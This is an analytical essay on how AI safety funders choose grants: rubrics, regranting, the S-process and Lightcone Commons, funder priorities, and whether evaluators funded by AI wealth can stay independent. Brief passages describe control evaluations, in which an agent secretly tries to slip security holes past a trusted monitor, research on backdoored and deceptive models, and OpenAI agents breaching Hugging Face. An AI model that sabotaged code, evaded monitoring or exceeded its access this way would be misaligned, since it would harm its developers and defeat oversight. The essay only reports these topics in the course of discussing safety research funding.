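Hardly anyone in AI safety grantmaking has this outside experience. In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group published a quick census of the AI safety grantmaking staff at five funders: Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures. It relied on LinkedIn profiles and the biographies on the funders' websites. Six people had worked at charities outside effective altruism, but none seemed to have evaluated grants there. Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, worked at Longview, but not on its AI team.

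The census could have missed jobs that people left off their profiles, though the funders saw a draft a week before publication and had a chance to correct it. Its author also had a grievance, because all five funders had declined to support the advocacy group, which then closed.

The census grew out of a complaint that these funders neglect a standard technique, the scoring rubric. Its author had spent five years helping US counties choose which homelessness services to fund. Applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored whatever the counties couldn't measure, and everyone could see the final ranking. Coefficient, by contrast, publishes criteria such as track record and cost-effectiveness but weighs them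 "holistically", and its rejection of the advocacy group contained no scores.

Grantmakers have several replies. One worried that if advocacy groups were scored on meetings with Congress, they would arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Another once liked the idea of estimating how much each project reduces the chance of catastrophe, but came to think such estimates are too hard to get right. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it can't have a single set of criteria. He also doubted that any well-functioning fund has formal criteria, but the county programmes have them and work well.

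A rubric works well for funding homeless shelters because people broadly agree that a good shelter puts more people in clean beds. Nobody knows how many points an AI safety group should get for a research paper or a meeting with a senator, so a rubric would make decisions more consistent but not necessarily better. Still, publishing rough weights would take little work and would help applicants decide where to apply. A grantmaker could overrule the score and write down why. After a few years, the funder could check whether the grants that followed the scores had done better than the exceptions.

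### Going out to find projects

Active grantmaking uses scarce staff to improve the supply of projects. The grantmaker picks a neglected problem, works out what kind of organisation could help, looks for someone to run it and offers them money to start it. Mendel spends most of his time on this work, which includes writing calls for proposals and persuading researchers to take up particular questions.

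About a year before Mendel wrote his post, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel talked to Gross several times and encouraged him to think bigger. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal later received a $1 million grant and founded Theorem, a startup that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A grantmaker who only approved or rejected applications would have funded only the $10,000 request.

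Founders risk building what the grantmaker wants instead of what they know how to do. Few applicants will tell someone with $1 million to offer that his idea is bad. The work is also slow, with no guarantee of a grant, and Hazell warns that people who need a clearly defined task can waste a lot of time on it.

### Letting projects come to the funder

An open call reaches people the grantmaker has never met, but someone has to read all the applications. A single request for proposals can bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient paused its call for AI governance proposals partly to free up staff for active grantmaking.

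At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is high enough. The threshold was usually between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. In the 16 months that Bergal and colleagues cover, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half of those that passed a quick first look. It paid 327 grants, which implies about 870 applications. The median reply took 29 days, which is impressive given that most of the managers had other full-time jobs.

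A narrower call for proposals brings in fewer applications. The Astralis Foundation limited its call this autumn to work on middle powers, and its budget allows for between five and 100 grants. Applications closed on 23 October, so the last decisions are due by about 18 December.

### Regranting

Regranting spreads decisions among people who already have other jobs. One critic of Coefficient sent the organisation a list of about ten people who would make good technical grantmakers. Many of them didn't want to give up research but would have been interested in a regranting budget.

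Regrantors have given small amounts so far. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants from 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. At that average, giving away the middle forecast of $1.6 billion a year would take more than 100,000 grants annually. Regranting on this scale is a way to find promising projects early, but larger funders would still have to pay for those projects to grow.

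Regrantors did some of that in the programme's 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who want to blog about AI, because he thought existing funders had overlooked it. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research when it was about to run out of money. Apart had complained that Open Philanthropy engaged little with its grants.

Much of the money went to well-known organisations, though. Forethought, which studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors, or 18% of everything the programme gave in the cycle. Eight projects received more than half of the total. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, while acknowledging that he had meant to spend his budget on individuals studying scheming in AI models. These may all be excellent grants, but a regrantor has less of an advantage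 in judging an organisation that other funders already know.

Regranting also changes which mistakes a field makes. Suppose five people consider every project separately, and each has a 30% chance of recognising a good one and a 5% chance of being fooled by a bad one. The result depends on how many of them have to agree:

| Who has to say yes | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
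| A single reviewer | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of five regrantors | 83% | 23% |
| At least three of a five-person committee | 16% | 0.1% |

If missing a good project is the bigger danger, the regrantors are by far the best method. If a bad project could do serious harm, for example by making an AI system more dangerous, the committee looks much better. Real regrantors talk to each other and share friends, so their judgments are less independent than assumed here, and the three methods differ less.

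### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, which keeps individual judgments separate but combines the money. It works like this:

1. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, skim every application. At least one of them investigates each in more detail.
2. For each project they evaluate, they draw a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve usually falls, because a group's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its fifth. They also write notes explaining their view.
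3. Software simulates the grants that would follow from everyone's curves.
4. The recommenders vote on which topics to discuss, argue about them in meetings and revise their curves.
5. The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money they want to put behind each person's judgment. They can still adjust the final grants.

In the 2025 round, twelve recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn, split into a main track, a fairness track and a freedom track. They recommended $34.33 million in grants, compared with an advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund reported that an earlier round also slightly exceeded its estimated range, reaching $21.29 million, including $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants. A dozen part-time people can evidently find more to fund than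 the donor had planned for. That suggests donors like the recommendations, though it doesn't prove they are good.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs, launched Lightcone Commons this summer to offer much the same method to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a version of the S-process. Mowshowitz has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and signed up as an evaluator for the new platform's first round.

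On Lightcone Commons, each evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them, with an amount for each. Funders make a similar list, which can include projects, evaluators or both. When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the one with the higher limit pays the rest.

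In a small example, a donor gives two evaluators, Ana and Ben, $150,000 each. They are considering a fellowship and a testing lab, neither of which can use more than $200,000. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks a dollar would do.

| Where the money goes | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, first $100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Fellowship, second $100,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Lab, first $100,000 | 4 | 5 |
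| Lab, second $100,000 | 1 | 3 |

Both rank the fellowship's first $100,000 highest, so they each pay $50,000 towards it and have $100,000 left. Ana spends hers on the fellowship's second $100,000. Ben thinks a second $100,000 would do almost nothing there, so he funds the lab. The fellowship gets $200,000 and the lab gets $100,000.

Without the platform, each might have assumed that nobody else would pay. Ana would have given $150,000 to the fellowship, and Ben would have given $100,000 to the fellowship and $50,000 to the lab. The fellowship would have $50,000 more than it could use, and the lab would have half of what it gets with coordination.

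The scores only rank each person's own options, so Ben can't gain influence by giving everything a 10. The donor sets each person's influence through the budgets. If the donor came to trust Ben more and changed the budgets to $100,000 for Ana and $200,000 for Ben, the fellowship would get about $167,000 and the lab about $133,000.

Ben can still gain by lying. Suppose he knows Ana's list and pretends not to care about the fellowship. Ana has to pay for its first $100,000 alone, so she can afford only another $50,000 for it, and Ben puts all his money into the lab. Each project gets $150,000. This does 7% more good than the honest result by Ben's scores, but 12.5% less by Ana's. Lightcone Commons says its rule for splitting costs is imperfect but good enough. By default, evaluators and funders can see each other's lists, which makes a lie like Ben's easier to notice but also easier to plan.

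The platform helps a field with few grantmakers mainly by saving donors time. Habryka thinks a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish a round in two or three hours. He recommends about ten hours for choosing among unfamiliar evaluators, and 50 for picking projects directly. A new evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. Evaluators can also consider recent applications to Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so those applicants don't have to apply again.

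On top of their grants, funders pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. In a $20 million round, evaluators would share up to $400,000. Evaluators therefore earn more when donors entrust more money to them, whether or not the grants work out. This rewards good judgment only as far as donors can recognise it, and it also rewards being famous or persuasive.

Habryka expected the first round to total between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders put in another $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and the other tentative contributions came to a little over $9 million, so the round could lose some of that money and still meet Tallinn's condition. Its evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI. By mid-November the participants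 had settled the grants on Lightcone Commons. Funders have two months to send the money after committing it, so it is much too early to know how the projects will turn out.

One reader objected that quarterly rounds would make applicants wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka replied that the average wait after the first round would be closer to two months, and that he hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. For urgent cases, funders can give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into that person's budget. People who spot good projects early can therefore keep making grants, while those who choose badly run out of money unless a funder gives them more. This cleverly combines regranting with a slower group decision, although it rewards people for predicting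 what the other evaluators will like.

### What went wrong with FTX regranting

The FTX Future Fund was the best-funded attempt at regranting, but it collapsed too soon to leave much of a record. It also kept its regrantors' names private, so outsiders can't easily match grants to the people who chose them. Manifund's early funding of Timaeus is a better-documented success.

In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, posted on LessWrong on 23 November, Young (2026) asked readers about errors other than the fraud itself. Young thinks the field may be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. The early discussion consisted of five comments, all by Young and Austin Chen, so it is a conversation between two well-informed people rather than an inquiry.

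Young had heard that friends in some social circles performed for regrantors, and that one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. These reports are second-hand and without names, but they are plausible because when a budget is secret, nobody outside the fund can ask whether a grant went to a friend. Young suggests stricter reporting of conflicts of interest, and perhaps prediction markets on whether Lightcone Commons' evaluators will fail to declare one.

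Chen thinks the major errors were "errors of omission not commission", meaning that the fund did more harm by what it failed to do than by the grants it made. If he is right, this supports letting more people approve grants. He respects the reason for keeping regrantors' names private, which was to avoid distorting relationships in the community, but suspects that it didn't really work. Manifund makes its regrantors' names public. Its record shows that one regrantor who supported Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects, so readers can decide whether that matters. But public regrantors get more requests from strangers and have to turn down friends openly.

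Nobody had properly investigated the donor either. Young thinks Coefficient should have paid for investigations of both Bankman-Fried and its own main funders, however awkward that would have been. Young also invites investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for funding.

### An "AI safety court"

Grantmakers also need a way to deal with accusations against applicants. At present each grantmaker decides how much gossip to believe. Chen proposes an "AI safety court" that would hear disputes, such as the row over Nonlinear, a charity whose former employees accused it of mistreating them. The court would publish its verdicts and reasoning, which selection committees and people who run events or shared workspaces could then use. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a community health team, but Chen doesn't think the team tries to act as a court, and it covers effective altruism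 more than AI safety.

A court like this could help both funders and applicants. In the case of the applicant who screamed at their staff, five funders might each hear a different version. One careful investigation would give all of them the same facts. It would also give the applicant a chance to answer, whereas today an applicant may never learn that they lost a grant because of a rumour.

The same reach makes errors more harmful. Someone who loses a grant because of a false rumour can still try another funder, but every funder would see a wrong public verdict. The court could not legally compel witnesses to appear or hand over documents, and people it condemned might sue for defamation. Young wants some kind of reporting system, perhaps several, but doesn't know how to avoid a chilling effect.

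Chen's other suggestion, mediation or arbitration, would be easier to start with. Both sides agree in advance to accept an arbitrator, and the result can stay private. Funders could pay for it and write it into their grant agreements, so that a dispute between a founder and an employee goes to someone with time to hear it. This would do less to warn other funders, but the field could learn whether people trust the process before anyone publishes a verdict.

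### Does any method pick better grants?

No one has shown that any of these methods picks better grants than the others. Funders usually point to their successes, such as MATS and Theorem for Coefficient and Timaeus for Manifund. These examples show that small early grants can have large effects, but any funder that makes hundreds of grants will have a few successes. A fair comparison would also count the grants that achieved nothing and the rejected projects that did well with other funding.

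Comparing grantmaking methods would also require many grants. Suppose 10% of the grants chosen by one method become major successes, and 15% of those chosen by another do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 680 grants from each method. Manifund's regrantors have made 331 since the programme began. Someone would also have to define a major success without relying on what other funders gave later.

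Funders could learn something from smaller tests. Because Lightcone Commons imports applications that other funders have received, two sets of evaluators can judge the same projects without seeing each other's views. If they disagree about most of them, at least one set is adding little beyond personal taste. The Long-Term Future Fund could choose by lottery among applications that score close to its threshold, then compare the applicants it funded with those it rejected two years later. It would give up very little, since its managers already consider those applications about equally good.

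## Which work should the new money pay for?

Even without the crash that Chen asks about, funders disagree about the field's main problem. Some worry about AI agents roughly as capable as a skilled person. Others think that the real danger is superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and that most work on weaker systems is a distraction.

For now, Coefficient Giving's answer matters more than all the others combined. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, expects Longview to spend $350 million on AI safety this year, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, $100 million. With Coefficient's $1 billion and five smaller funders, the total comes to nearly $1.8 billion. That is probably too high, because some funders give through each other and many of the figures are guesses. The Longview estimate, for example, is double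 the amount added to its website in the first half of the year. Coefficient would still account for more than half of the spending.

Among the smaller funders, Macroscopic concentrates on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AIs. Jaan Tallinn wants to restrict AI development directly, through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. His approach makes sense for someone who thinks the labs are moving too fast for research to catch up.

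### Coefficient's broad portfolio

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, wasn't sure which danger would come first, so its call for technical research, *Request for Proposals* (2025), sought some techniques for agents near human level and others that could scale to superintelligence. It noted that many researchers expected human-level AI within a decade, and warned that such systems could be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers never intended.

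The starred topics among the call's 21 areas tended to involve experiments on existing models. One was finding inputs that make a model competently pursue a goal its developers had tried to forbid. Open Philanthropy excluded plain mistakes because it expected those to disappear as models improved, whereas skilful rule-breaking gets more dangerous. Another was backdoors, where researchers deliberately build a model that misbehaves on certain inputs, then test whether other researchers can catch or fix it. Unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous facts, got no star. Open Philanthropy wrote that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information.

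Coefficient Giving's newer call, Project Tailwind, is for founders. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries whose failures can cause serious harm. Aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had nothing similar. On this view, the field lacks institutions as well as research results. Coefficient's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* had already said that most useful activities had no significant project devoted to them, because funders received no promising applications. It mentioned policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave.

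The sums have changed too. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving offers founders $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million in August alone to technical safety, security and building up the field, about as much as in all of 2025. One of its teams plans only for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. So the portfolio is still broad, but it now includes a large bet on short timelines.

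### Only superintelligence

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a 2026 post by an anonymous regrantor, argues against funding such a wide range of work. The author made millions in cryptocurrency, has given most of it away, and now also directs a private donor's money through Lightcone Commons.

The post puts the combined existential risk from engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and cyberattacks "somewhere in the low 10s of %s". By contrast, it says unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly end in catastrophe unless alignment theory gets much better. The author expects unaligned superintelligence by default, because developers are moving from models that mostly imitate human text towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

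Someone who believes this has little reason to fund most current AI safety work. The author's objections are specific:

- Evaluations can warn people about a dangerous system but can't make it safe, and the field already spends far too much on them.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will probably help developers build more powerful systems before it helps anyone align them. The author considers it "mostly harmful to fund", with rare exceptions.
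- Training programmes often become a pipeline to the labs.

The author would rather fund theory that might still hold for a strongly superintelligent system, efforts to get AI researchers to produce such theory, and very capable people who haven't yet worked out what to do. Most grants will be under $50,000.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, sees interpretability differently. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists a 2026 Schmidt call offering $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Schmidt Sciences is therefore willing to pay up to twenty times the regrantor's usual limit for work that the regrantor thinks is probably doing damage. If the regrantor is right, a donor who gives to both is funding some work that undermines the rest.

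The narrow strategy's weakness is that it depends so heavily on one probability. A donor who thinks unaligned superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe should still take the risk very seriously, but would have much less reason to turn down everything else.

### Outside the United States and China

The Astralis Foundation expects similar technology but favors diplomacy. It thinks AI systems able to automate AI research will likely exist within a decade, perhaps much sooner, and that the first ones will almost certainly be American or Chinese. The dangers it lists include weapons, misaligned AI, and a company or small group gaining power that nobody else can check. Better alignment research alone wouldn't solve that last problem, since a dictator could use a perfectly obedient AI.

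Its $10 million call is therefore for work that would give some influence to other countries, such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Some have companies that the chip supply chain depends on, and others could provide independent evaluators or neutral inspectors for an agreement between the great powers. The goal is for these governments to recognise what is at stake, build leverage, and then use it to make AI safer.

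The EU's AI Act brought in the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies, and other countries copied Britain's AI Safety Institute. These precedents are good evidence that middle powers can act first, but weaker evidence that doing so changes what an American lab does when safety gets expensive.

Inspectors would also need a way to check compliance. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* calls for technical analysis of how anyone would enforce a rule on computing power in practice. Without that analysis, an offer by a country such as Singapore to verify a US–China agreement wouldn't help much.

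### One project, two verdicts

Suppose a small group wants $50,000 to test ways of supervising AI agents that write software. It would run a control evaluation, which tests whether AIs would succeed if they secretly tried to sabotage their developers.

The group splits into two teams. The red team controls the agent and tries to slip a security hole into the code. The blue team designs the supervision. For example, it might have a weaker but trusted model read every change and send suspicious ones to a person. The blue team wins if the agent still does useful work and the sabotage fails.

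Coefficient would probably like this. It starred control evaluations in its 2025 call and asked for these same elements: realistic tasks, a supervision method and a strong red team. The anonymous regrantor would almost certainly say no. The regrantor notes that the founders of control research openly admit it isn't sufficient for superintelligence, and adds that it is "somewhat likely to backfire horribly".

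The two funders could agree on what control research achieves and still disagree about funding it. Suppose a control research programme removes 1% of the risk from near-human AI, and a theory programme of the same cost removes 0.2% of the risk from superintelligence. Neither reduces the other risk. The broad funder estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe from each source, while the narrow funder estimates 2% from near-human AI and 60% from superintelligence.

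| | Risk removed by control research | Risk removed by theory |
|---|---|---|
| Broad funder | 0.10 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| Narrow funder | 0.02 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |

The figures are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact size. More facts about the project wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about the world the project will be used in.

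Control research could also reduce the risk from superintelligence indirectly, though. Near-human AIs may end up doing most alignment research, and someone would have to stop them from sabotaging it. If control removes even 0.17% of the superintelligence risk this way, the narrow funder should prefer it to theory. This is awkward for the regrantor, whose own list of fundable projects includes getting automated researchers to develop alignment theory. The best answer available is that theory needs less supervision than other research, because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. But that check doesn't cover the decision about what to prove.

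### What newcomers learn to work on

New money can only pay for research that somebody knows how to do, and fellowships shape what newcomers know. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December, Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four programmes: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg then tagged each entry by research theme to see which themes the field is focusing on. Garg has been applying for jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and so isn't a mentor promoting a favourite topic.

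A count like this is a better guide to the supply of future researchers than to spending. A mentor's stream at MATS may take several full-time fellows, while a project elsewhere may have a few part-time volunteers, but each counts as one entry. An entry can also have several tags, so the themes overlap. One theme is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Fellows who learn it this winter will be looking for jobs or grants next year, when the Anthropic money starts to arrive. A donor who prefers other research would need to pay for fellowships in it now to have many researchers to choose from then.

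### Has the field become too cautious?

Dan Braun, an AI safety researcher, argues that the field's jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replies that some ambitious work was a poor use of the people who did it.

The anonymous regrantor agrees with Braun. The post describes "huge amounts of money" going to prestigious projects whose value is easy to explain, while many of the best cheap opportunities get nothing. Coefficient's recent grants are evidence against Braun's view, at least at the top of the field. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that seeks rigorous grounds for believing a superintelligent system is safe. Coefficient also approved $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12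 days after the first conversation.

But both grants went to people with impressive reputations, so they are little evidence of what happens to an unknown 24-year-old with a strange idea. That researcher still needs a salary and may sensibly choose a topic that a future employer will recognise. Braun's complaint could be true of them even though Irving has more money than he can immediately spend.

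Shlegeris has a stake in this too. Redwood is best known for control research, which aims at nearer and more testable problems, and Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. But his point about people is good. Good researchers are still scarce even as money becomes plentiful, so when a project fails, the years they spent on it are a bigger loss to the field than their salaries.

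A hypothetical example shows why this argument is so hard to settle. Suppose an ambitious project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units, and an ordinary one has a 60% chance of a result worth 5. The ambitious project is worth 5 units on average and the ordinary one 3. If the ambitious project's chance of success is really 2%, it is worth only 2 units. Twenty ambitious projects would all fail 36% of the time if each had a 5% chance of success, and 67% of the time if each had a 2% chance. So even if Shlegeris could point to twenty straight failures, they wouldn't show that the projects were bad bets.

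Funding ambitious projects in stages makes more sense than deciding in general whether to fund them. Tailwind's smallest grants let a founder spend about a year finding out whether an idea works, and the founder can ask for more after three months if it goes well. This approach suits projects that show early signs of progress better than pure theory, where a researcher may have nothing to show for two years and then solve the problem.

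### What could absorb billions?

Paying for computing power is the easiest way to spend much more without finding many more people. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution will spend the money on researchers, AI models that help with their reasoning, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It rules out large training runs, which could have used up the whole grant.

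The table shows how quickly the 10,400 jobs implied by the middle forecast shrink in number when each researcher costs more.

| Pay and overheads per person | Computing per person | People that $2.6 billion supports |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | None | 10,400 |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | 5,200 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | 2,600 |
| $500,000 | $2 million | 1,040 |

The bottom rows look manageable for a field of this size. The question is whether a researcher with $2 million of computing does several times as much good as one with $250,000.

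The choice depends on how easily the researcher can tell good results from bad ones. Resolution argues that theory has an advantage because it has more sources of "ground truth" than experiments that just push up a score. An AI can attempt a proof a thousand times, and a computer can reject every wrong attempt. But a person still has to judge whether the theorem describes a real AI system or only a convenient imaginary one, and that takes longer when there are a thousand correct proofs. Similarly, running more attacks in a control evaluation takes only computing power, but someone has to notice when the test no longer resembles real work.

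Individuals can also do a lot with smaller computing grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to people studying the safety of models whose weights anyone can download. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin. Foresight worries that AI is concentrating power, so it wants more people to have access to computing. For a donor who shares that worry, fifty grants of $1 million would be better than one $50 million grant to a large organisation, even if that organisation did slightly better research.

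Established organisations that collect data can probably grow fast as well, because benchmarks and datasets take fairly predictable amounts of staff and computing. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, at least 2.7 times as much per year as Coefficient gave it over the previous four. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity.

Higher salaries absorb money too, but they help only if they bring in people who would otherwise do something less useful. When two safety groups bid for the same researcher, the winner pays more and the field gets no extra research. Hiring from a frontier lab can add research. Resolution says its pay is well above nonprofit norms, though it can't match the labs' equity. That equity may matter less after the lock-up ends, because an Anthropic engineer who already has several million dollars can afford a pay cut. Coefficient Giving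 thinks many people at frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

Policy work and new organisations will be slower to grow. Donors can't simply hire a thousand people who understand both AI and the Dutch parliament, and more money doesn't make a minister's time easier to get. Coefficient Giving calls talent "the most important constraint to impact", and founders are probably the scarcest talent. But Astralis's $10 million is so small beside the rest of the field's spending that work on middle powers could probably grow several times before it ran out of people. A new donor could pay for that growth with much less than the cost of Resolution.

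The safest use for most of the new money is computing and expansion at groups whose results others can check. Donors who doubt Coefficient's view of the risk have good reason to fund something else. Another $10 million for work that Coefficient already likes adds 1% to its budget for the year. The same amount would pay for at least 200 grants of the anonymous regrantor's size, and even a donor who finds the post's probabilities too extreme might want to fund a few of those researchers.

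## Can groups funded by AI wealth judge AI companies independently?

Some of the groups that hope for Anthropic's money also evaluate the company. They test its models, review its risk reports and sometimes say publicly that it got something wrong. If a group's donors hold their wealth in Anthropic shares, a damaging report could cost those donors money, and the group might soften it to keep its funding.

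The strength of the pressure depends on how a group is funded. A lab that pays for its own evaluation can hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apollo Research also asks labs to pay the market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Those rules are sensible, but Apollo still has a reason to want labs to hire it again.

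A foundation that holds a lab's shares can decline to renew a grant, and it has less to give if the shares fall. Lab employees can also decline to renew their own gifts. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

An evaluator has far more reason to worry about offending its donors than about reducing their wealth. If a harsh report by Transluce lowered Anthropic's share price by 2%, and the company's employees cut their gifts in proportion, Transluce would lose about 0.6% of its revenue. If the report offended those employees and they stopped giving, Transluce would lose 32%.

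A group that keeps donated shares has a more direct interest in the share price. A group with $5 million in Anthropic stock would lose $100,000 from that 2% fall, regardless of how its donors felt about the report. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that own equity in the company they evaluate.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation?

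After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Coefficient Giving's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research was less directly tied to that work than Stan suggests when he says it "bought the investigation".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, worked for Redwood but was under contract to METR. OpenAI did not pay METR a fee, but gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. Coefficient's grant supports Redwood, so it may have paid for little or none of the investigation.

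Redwood depends on a few large grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned essay that draws on tax filings, reports that Redwood's revenue was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, so it drew on its savings. Coefficient's grant is more than twelve times that year's spending, and Redwood would struggle to replace a funder of that size.

But the funders' known stake is in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. The nonprofit that now holds Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's shares would have gained if the investigation had driven customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, but lost if it had frightened investors away from AI altogether. It's hard to say which way this would have biased Redwood, if at all.

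The field's own rules are weak on financial ties to competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. In November OpenAI named as an assessor Goodfire, an interpretability company in which its competitor Anthropic had invested in 2025. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

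### METR and its critics

METR matters more than most evaluators because Anthropic now gives a METR team access similar to what its own employees have. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by frontier lab employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a looser rule, under which METR could accept gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

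METR's named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August.

Kevin Bass thinks these rules don't address the main problem. In a September post on X, Bass (2026) wrote of METR that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He argued that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and funds the organisations that fund METR, so METR "cannot afford to disrupt that growth".

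The payroll claim is wrong if METR follows its own rules. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its donors, but the two are indirectly linked. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient had funded. Gyges says this "feels like a shell game" and thinks RAND probably got the money on a tacit understanding that it would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of that total. METR also takes money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

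Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has defended the organisation by saying it is "not the Anthropic Foundation". That fairly describes its past funding, most of which came from Facebook wealth. The defence will be less convincing if Anthropic's founders and employees start giving through Coefficient.

Bass also argues that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic, and that Anthropic's wealth funds increasingly loud warnings about AI, which help both the company and the groups that want to regulate it. These accusations are in tension, but if both are accepted, a mild report can be taken as protecting the shares and an alarming one as feeding the hype, so no METR report could count as evidence against them.

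Gyges's better objection is that a group that accepts free tokens is accepting something valuable, because labs meter access to their models in tokens and sell them for cash. METR used the OpenAI credits to study OpenAI's own incident, which did little for METR's finances. But free tokens for its other research save it money, and a lab could withdraw them. Replacing the $400,000 would have taken about 0.6% of METR's new commitments, so METR could afford to pay for at least some of the tokens it now gets free.

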